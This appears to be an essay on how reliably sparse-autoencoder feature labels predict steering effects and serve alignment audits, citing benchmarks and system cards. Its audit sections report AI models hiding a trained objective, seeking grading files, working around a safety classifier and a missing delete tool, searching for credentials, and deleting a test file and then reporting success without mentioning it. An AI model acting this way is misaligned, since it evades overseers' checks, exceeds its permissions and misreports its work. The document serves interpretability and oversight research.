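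In these tests, a neuron's activity was a fairly good guide to its effect, but GPT-4 lost much of the information when it put the activity into words. The tests also favoured neurons that detect concepts, because every concept tested was already in the prompt, whereas steering usually has to introduce one that isn't there. Huang and colleagues also noticed what McCann later called collision. They expected neurons explained as "numerical values" to detect numbers in the first layer and compare them in the middle layers, so they used two tasks per concept.

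### What AxBench measured

AxBench is a benchmark that compares steering methods on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from Neuronpedia's automated labels, 500 for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions, such as a request for travel tips. A language model then scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept.

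The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A response with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. The team tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

They also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over the four layers.

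| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe (a direction trained only to detect) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

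The lowest possible nonzero score is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the responses steered by a labelled feature scored zero.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which were mostly written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini and tend to describe single words. The detection score of 0.695 supports this explanation, since a feature that fit its label should detect the concept better. But they also searched each dictionary for the feature that best detected the concept in their training examples. This raised detection to 0.917 without improving steering. Labels that described more accurately when features are active would therefore probably not have improved steering on this test.

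The linear probe, which doesn't use features, also shows that detecting a concept well doesn't guarantee steering well. It detects concepts about as well as any method in the table but steers worse than the features do.

The name "the baseball direction" could refer to any of three directions, because ReFT-r1, the difference of averages and the probe each produce one direction per concept from the same training examples. The three directions detect the concept almost equally well, but their steering scores are 0.543, 0.239 and 0.098, respectively. Readers who know only the concept and the examples can't tell which of these effects to expect, so the name has to include the method.

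### Were the labels or the features to blame?

For a given feature and strength, the label affects only what the judge looks for, not what the model writes. Scores can therefore be poor because the feature does little, or because it does something the label doesn't mention.

Arad and colleagues kept AxBench's labels and removed features with low output scores. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores in *AxBench*, but their own rerun of the test without the filter is the fairer baseline.

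| Features steered in Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as scored in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only those with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31, compared with the rerun. In layer 31, three-quarters of the apparent gain came from repeating the experiment, perhaps because the instructions were different or because the judge is inconsistent. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, while the averages for other methods include all 500 concepts. Still, the filter didn't rewrite any labels, so the remaining gain is evidence that many of the original features worked poorly for steering.

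In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels as well. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For every feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the feature was active. If that share passed a threshold, they treated the feature as predicting a tag. They matched features to tags by how well these predictions agreed with the real tags, dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the best 50 pairs.

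On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as the LoRA baseline in *AxBench*, though prompting still worked better. With an "alcohol" feature amplified, the model told a user that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir" and then advised them to drink responsibly. With a "dinosaur" feature amplified, it proposed dinosaur names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school.

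Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features, using their Neuronpedia labels, and got results broadly in line with AxBench's. The features their method selected did better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. This again suggests that the difference comes from the features rather than the labels, although a feature that closely follows a popular topic may also be easy to label.

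Surprisingly, leaving out the output score made only a modest difference. Features chosen only for when they were active had the effects their tags suggested, whereas a similar choice had not helped in AxBench. The selection rules may explain why the results differed. AxBench used a feature's highest activation anywhere in a text, so a feature for the single word "baseball" could be selected. Jørgensen and Hansen required, at a minimum, that a feature be active on more than 5% of a post's tokens, which favours features that stay active throughout a discussion of a topic. Such features seem more likely to turn a whole answer towards the topic.

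Other differences helped the new labels. Tags are short and name familiar topics, and prompting scored better with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each feature, and say that *AxBench* used one value for all of them. But *AxBench* describes choosing a strength for every concept, so this supposed difference can't account for the gap, though the newer study had more responses per feature on which to base the choice.

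Judging errors lowered some scores. For example, one steered biography described Walt Disney as a small brown bird who grew up among finches, but the judge gave it zero for the concept "ornithology".

The evidence shows that both the labels and the features were at fault, and that the choice of feature mattered a good deal, but it doesn't show exactly how much each contributed. A cleaner test would steer each feature once and have the judge rate the same responses against the old label and the new one, so that any difference in ratings would come from the wording alone.

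Dictionaries do contain features whose labels predict their effects, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer. But 50 pairs selected from a dictionary of about 131,000 features are weak evidence about the rest. Someone who picks a feature by its automated label will probably still get a result closer to the one in AxBench.

### Do better-labelled dictionaries steer better?

If labels were a good guide to effects, dictionaries with high-scoring labels would be better for steering. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 dictionaries across three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each dictionary, they averaged the detection scores of automated labels and used AxBench's method to measure steering on 100 features.

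They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of dictionaries:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The rank correlation between the quality of a dictionary's labels and how well the dictionary worked for steering was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, this means that the dictionary with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

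The relationship was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries. τ was 0.54 with about 50 features active per token and 0.18 with 160. It was slightly negative at 520 and 820, but with 15 dictionaries at each level, these values are compatible with no relationship.

A correlation across dictionaries doesn't tell us whether, within one dictionary, the features with better labels are also better for steering. One design might produce cleaner features overall, which could improve both the labels and the steering. The result is therefore more relevant to choosing a dictionary than to choosing a feature within it by its label.

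Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them concentrated or spread out the model's next-token probabilities, a measure that doesn't depend on the features' labels. Steering scores were on average 53% higher than with features selected by output score. The correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to about zero, so among the selected features, better labels no longer went with better steering on average.

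### Three features called "references to coffee"

None of these averages show what happens when people steer separately with several features that share a label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) include a small test of this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They were trying to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers.

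The basic results held up. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita". When the researchers amplified a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", the model answered coffee instead.

Over 150 features had "coffee" in their labels, including three labelled exactly "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29. The table summarises how the model continued the same sentence about a favourite drink with each of the three amplified.

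| Strength | Layer 6, feature 25623 | Layer 19, feature 12587 | Layer 29, feature 30028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | margarita | margarita | margarita |
| 2 | margarita, then coffee in the morning | margarita | margarita |
| 5 | "coffee" repeated, barely a sentence | coffee | margarita |
| 10 | strings of coffee words | coffee | coffee |
| 20 | strings of coffee words | "a cup of black", with cream | coffee |
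| 30 | gibberish | strings of words such as "beans" | coffee |

Ronge and colleagues conclude that features with the same label behave differently, which is true at any given strength. At strength 5, one feature ruins the text, another steers the model towards coffee and the third has no effect. But all three steer the model towards coffee at some strength, so the label was a fair guide to the topic, though not to the strength needed. The strengths probably differ partly because the features are in different layers. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, so the same addition has less effect there.

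A test prompt that fits the label can make a wrong label look right, as the layer 29 feature shows. The feature is active on the letters "coff", in "coffin" as well as "coffee". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Amplifying it after "My favorite drink is" produced "coffee" because the sentence was already about drinks.

It is fairer to compare features in the same layer. Layer 18 has five features with different labels that all mention coffee or cafés. At strength 10, steering with three of them produced text about a coffee drinker. The fourth, labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", produced text about wine with dinner. A reader could not have predicted the effect of the fifth from its label, "coffee and its cultural significance". Its text began with a dark roast and drifted to tea, and at higher strengths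 it contained little except grades of tea leaf.

The labels didn't separate the five features by their activity either. The team wrote ten terms to fit each label and measured how active all five features were on every set. The intended feature was the most active in only two of the five sets.

### How fragile is steering?

In other examples from the same study, steering had effects that would be hard to predict from a label, and some of them changed with strength. With a tennis feature at strength 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. With a feature for the effects of coffee on health, the model gave coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at strength 6. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength reported.

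Each example is a single continuation, and the model chooses its words with some randomness. Any small change to the model might have turned baseball into soccer, so that example is weak evidence about the tennis feature. Suppression is hard to judge for the same reason. Without steering, the model included a cup of coffee in its description of an ideal breakfast. Slightly suppressing the "cultural significance" feature removed the coffee, and suppressing it twice as much brought the coffee back.

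The dictionaries may also be partly responsible. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 well with dictionaries from the same collection, although their method worked on Gemma. Ronge and colleagues found that steering in late layers tended to have little influence, but their own layer 29 feature worked and kept the text fluent at strengths from 10 to 30. Arad and colleagues found most of their output features in late layers. Some late features may have seemed inert only because the steering was too weak.

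The effect of steering can change with the strength, the prompt and the layer, but a label never includes any of these. "Amplifying the tennis feature makes the model write about tennis" is a claim about some range of strengths and some kinds of prompt, and no one can check it until both are specified.

### How to test a whole cluster

A proper test would take many clusters of features that share a label within one dictionary, such as McCann's ten "she" features, and steer with each feature separately. It would use a range of strengths, scaled to each feature's own highest activation, and generate many continuations at each strength. Some prompts should separate rival meanings, as the funeral sentence separates "coffee" from "coff". Judges would describe how the text changed without seeing the label.

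The comparison group matters as much as the clusters, since two features with the same label may have similar steering effects only because their directions are nearly the same. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* is relevant to this problem.

In experiments on several steering methods and tasks, this 2026 paper found that features whose directions are close to that of a probe for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well. The test should therefore include pairs of features that have different labels but directions as similar as those of pairs that share a label. If features steer as much alike in both kinds of pair, the label adds no information about the effect of steering beyond the angle between the directions.

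The results also have to be reported for each feature. If ten features labelled "coffee" each raise the share of answers that mention coffee by 50 percentage points, a reader can rely on the label. If five raise it by 100 points and five do nothing, the average is the same, but a reader who picks a feature by its label has an even chance of getting one with no effect.

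## Labels in audits of models

An auditor who picks a feature by its label is as likely to choose the wrong one as someone who picks a feature for steering, but will have more trouble noticing the mistake. Someone who amplifies a "coffee" feature can see from the output whether the model writes about coffee. But if a "deception" feature stays inactive throughout an audit, the model may be honest, or the auditor may be watching the wrong feature.

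An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has objectives that its behaviour doesn't reveal. An auditor can use a label as a search term, by searching a list of labels for "deception" and monitoring the features that match. A label can also be a hint, when the auditor starts from the features that are active while the model behaves oddly and reads their labels to decide which to examine. Finally, a label can be part of the evidence, in a finding such as "a deception feature was active while the model wrote this answer". A wrong label can decide the outcome of the audit if it is used as a search term or as evidence, but it does little harm as a hint, because the auditor will soon see what the feature responds to.

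### A model with a known secret

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which teams of researchers looked for an objective that their colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as human judges would. These colleagues made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that all 52 errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

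The model also exploited errors outside the 47. Only what it had learned about reward models connected these errors with the 47, so the researchers concluded that it had a general objective of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit having this objective.

Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Three had a sample of the training data. After some time to explore, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain it and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours. The three teams with the data succeeded, and the fourth failed.

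Some of the teams' methods needed no access to the model's activations, such as asking the model to rate its own character. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. But the researcher who succeeded fastest used a sparse autoencoder and took 90 minutes. The winning team gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One feature was most active on training texts about errors in reward models. Once a team had found those texts, it could read the full list of errors in them or ask the model for everything it had learned about the errors.

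Here the team found the feature by its activity and recognised it from its texts, so a label could have saved some time but wasn't essential. Collision would also have done little harm, because if ten features had shared the label "reward model errors", any of them might have led to the same documents, and the team got its answer from those documents.

The researchers later found that they hadn't needed the model's activations for this. An ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the same texts equally well from the same prompt. Features worked better than semantic search when the starting text looked innocuous. A search for documents similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features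 on and off and determined that the features were causing the model to add the chocolate.

That intervention is much stronger evidence than a label, because it connects the features to the behaviour. We learn less about features from the game itself. Anthropic points out that a real audit may have no small set of documents that explains everything. The team without data failed, so we still don't know whether anyone could have found the objective from features alone.

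### Searching for "deception"

An auditor who starts from a label is in a worse position. Suppose ten features in a dictionary have the label "deception". Feature A is active when the model misleads a user. The other nine are active on text such as novels with lying characters or reports of fraud, but never when the model misleads anyone. The auditor has 10,000 transcripts, and the model misleads the user in 20 of them. For simplicity, assume that no transcript activates more than one of the ten features.

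| Features watched | Misleading transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 16 | 34 | 32% |
| Any one of the other nine | 0 | 150 | 0% |
| All ten | 16 | 1,384 | 1.1% |

An auditor who picks one of the ten features at random has a 90% chance of missing every misleading transcript, and may well conclude that the model is honest. Watching all ten avoids this mistake, but nearly 99% of the flagged transcripts are then harmless, and an auditor who treated the label as evidence would falsely accuse the model 1,384 times.

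Choosing the feature with the best detection score could make the auditor more likely to pick the wrong one. A judge can easily see that an excerpt from a novel is about deception, but an excerpt in which the model misleads someone may look like any other answer unless the judge knows the truth. Feature A, the only one the auditor needs, could therefore have the lowest score of the ten.

An auditor who has a few examples of the model misleading people can instead compare which features are active on those examples and on similar honest ones. This would probably find feature A, whatever its label.

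### Features in system cards

Anthropic searched in roughly this way when it monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on the tests Anthropic carried out before release. The company started from a list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting credit for a task without doing it as intended). For each concept, an automated system built contrasting pairs of examples and used them to identify features.

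The researchers then sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining clusters.

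The filtering is essential because a top-1% threshold will flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature. With 50 features and independent false alarms, about 40% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would be flagged for at least one feature. An alarming label on a flagged feature is therefore very weak evidence of a problem until someone has read the transcript.

In some published cases, the label was only a hint. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its work would be scored, and it eventually found them. Readers can judge this behaviour from the commands in the transcript, even if the feature's label is wrong.

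Some findings depend more on the label. In one task, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature was active while it considered this workaround. Anthropic worries that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions on actions that it represents as morally wrong. But the claim that the model represented the workaround as wrong depends heavily on the label. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of online notes on the card, reports that the feature is active on words like "dishonest". The model may only have been considering whether the workaround was honest, which people also do before acting innocently.

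Anthropic interpreted another set of alarming labels more cautiously. A safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it when launching the script. Features related to evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. Separate descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it considered its plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was bypassing a check but did not show that it thought this was wrong.

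The label also did not indicate which way a feature would push the model. In an episode where the model was searching for credentials, both amplifying and suppressing an "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the searching. Amplifying it made the model refuse to continue, while suppressing it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means.

### What an index adds to a published finding

The card's text mostly uses the indefinite article, as in "a 'strategic manipulation' feature", which is correct on Russell's account because more than one feature can fit a label. Readers can't tell from labels alone whether two episodes involve the same feature. In the permissions case, for example, one "policy violation" feature was active at first and another related to policy violations was active later. Readers can resolve such questions with the figures, which give an index beside each label. *White-Box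 Interpretability* lists the guilt feature as number 96697 and one for software vulnerabilities as number 1655515, which suggests a dictionary of well over a million features.

Outsiders can use the index to match features across figures, but they can't test feature 96697 because Anthropic has not published the model's weights or the dictionary. The index also doesn't guarantee that a feature's role stays constant. Anthropic trained the dictionary on one snapshot of the model, analysed several early versions, and found that a feature's effects often changed as training went on.

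Labelled features are much less prominent in two later system cards. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 relies on probes trained for each concern and on natural language autoencoders. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that these autoencoders had already helped the company trace a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to its training data. The section on the model's internals in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports only autoencoder descriptions, which have no feature index.

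A probe's name can be as misleading as a feature's label. In June, a probe named "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which the model found a finished solution in a project's history, used it and didn't tell the user. No one could have inferred this behavior from the name, but the flag was still useful because someone then examined the transcript.

### When no label matches

The cards also describe a concept that the model probably represented but that no labelled feature captured. In one episode from training Mythos Preview, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify tests, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of its activations mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens. Anthropic found a feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because they mentioned grading so often,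 and suspected that the dictionary was too small to contain the feature.

Anthropic tried again with a version of Mythos 5 and still couldn't measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders. As a further check, it built probes from pairs of prompts that did and didn't mention grading. In the coding tasks where the descriptions often mentioned graders, the probes gave higher readings on the transcripts that the descriptions had picked out, which makes it less likely that the descriptions were wrong. Anthropic suggests that either the dictionaries lacked the relevant features or its procedure for interpreting features was inadequate. In the second case, the dictionaries contained the features, but the labels didn't identify them. An auditor who searched for "grader" and found nothing would have been wrong to conclude that the model had no such representation.

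*Beyond the Black Box*, a study of how AI agents use tools, suggests how much a search by label can miss. The researchers trained a probe on features to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. They ranked the features by how well each one separated these classes, and only then labelled some of the best. In Gemma 3 27B, all five listed features have labels about passwords, accounts or logging in. In GPT-OSS 20B, only one of the five does, and the others include "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". Searching the GPT-OSS dictionary for "passwords" or "risk" would probably have missed four of the five.

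The Gemma labels are also not evidence that the model represents danger. The researchers assigned the risk levels by keyword, and the high-risk group included tools for changing passwords and registering users. A feature that responded only to passwords would therefore help to predict "high risk" even if the model did not represent those actions as risky.

A feature's number and label together can still be ambiguous if the layer is missing. The Gemma list includes two features numbered 10,969, one in layer 40 and one in layer 53, and both have labels about passwords and security.

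To test whether the features mattered, the researchers set some to zero and ran a similar probe, which predicts whether the agent needs a tool at all. Zeroing the ten best features from GPT-OSS changed the probe's answer in four cases out of ten. This shows that the probe depended on the features, but the researchers leave it to future experiments to test whether the agent did too.

### Labels as reasons for a decision

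The gap between a feature's activity and its effect disappears if the audited system makes its decisions directly from features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The system multiplies each feature's highest activation in the text by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so each feature's effect on the score is known exactly. It explains its decision by listing the labels of the features that contributed most.

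A wrong label would give a false reason, so the researchers kept only features whose labels predicted their activity well. A judge used each label to guess how strongly the feature would respond to various texts, and the rank correlation between the guesses and the true strengths had to be at least 0.7. On texts unlike the training data, the best version of the detector had an AUC of 0.959 with all the features and 0.953 with only the well-labelled ones. In a version that used public dictionaries without further training, the same filter reduced the AUC from 0.942 to 0.882. How much worse a detector performs without the badly labelled features therefore depends on the dictionary.

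The filter doesn't prevent two features from sharing a label, because it scores each label separately. Suppose two features are both labeled "formal transitions", and on a student's essay one adds 1.2 to the score for AI authorship while the other subtracts 0.9. A list of the largest contributions would show the same phrase as a reason both for and against AI authorship. To contest the decision, the student would need to see which passages activated each feature and how the two features differ.

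### Discovering concepts and acting on them

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) offers a general explanation of why sparse autoencoders succeed at some tasks and disappoint at others. Someone who already knows which concept to detect can collect examples and train a probe on them, whether or not a dictionary contains the right feature. A list of labelled features can suggest candidates when people don't know which concepts matter and so can't collect examples.

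*Beyond the Black Box* supports the advice about known concepts. Probes trained directly on activations predicted the need for a tool with 81.8% accuracy in GPT-OSS and 81.0% in Gemma, compared with 75.3% and 71.4% for probes that used features. On a second benchmark, the probes that used features did better in one of four comparisons. Anthropic's move from features to probes for concerns it had specified in advance also fits the advice, though the company doesn't give this as its reason.

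The text detector's task was known in advance, and its features did better on unfamiliar texts than a fully fine-tuned model, which had an AUC of 0.856. This appears to contradict Peng and colleagues' advice, though a fine-tuned model can learn quirks of its training data that a simple probe would not. A fairer test would compare the features with a probe trained on the same model's activations without a dictionary.

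As an example of discovery, Dugan and colleagues cite earlier research that used features to form hypotheses about what makes news stories engaging. One feature that predicted engagement had a label about surprise or shock. A researcher can test that link by having people mark which stories mention surprise and checking whether those stories were more engaging. This test doesn't use the feature, so it doesn't matter whether 20 others have the same label.

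The distinction explains much of the difference between the auditing game and the search for "deception". The winning researcher in the game didn't know the hidden objective, and a feature led to documents that anyone could read. An auditor searching for "deception" already knows the concept and relies on a label to find the feature that represents it, so collision can ruin the audit.

Bad labels can still hinder discovery. A long transcript can activate thousands of features, so most auditors will skim the labels and read example texts only for features that look suspicious. Labels written by a model are only as trustworthy as that model. In the auditing game, if a feature for reward-model errors had been labelled "cooking advice", auditors could easily have overlooked it among the real cooking features active on the omelette recipe. Auditors can reduce this risk by also reading example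 texts for a random sample of features whose labels look harmless.
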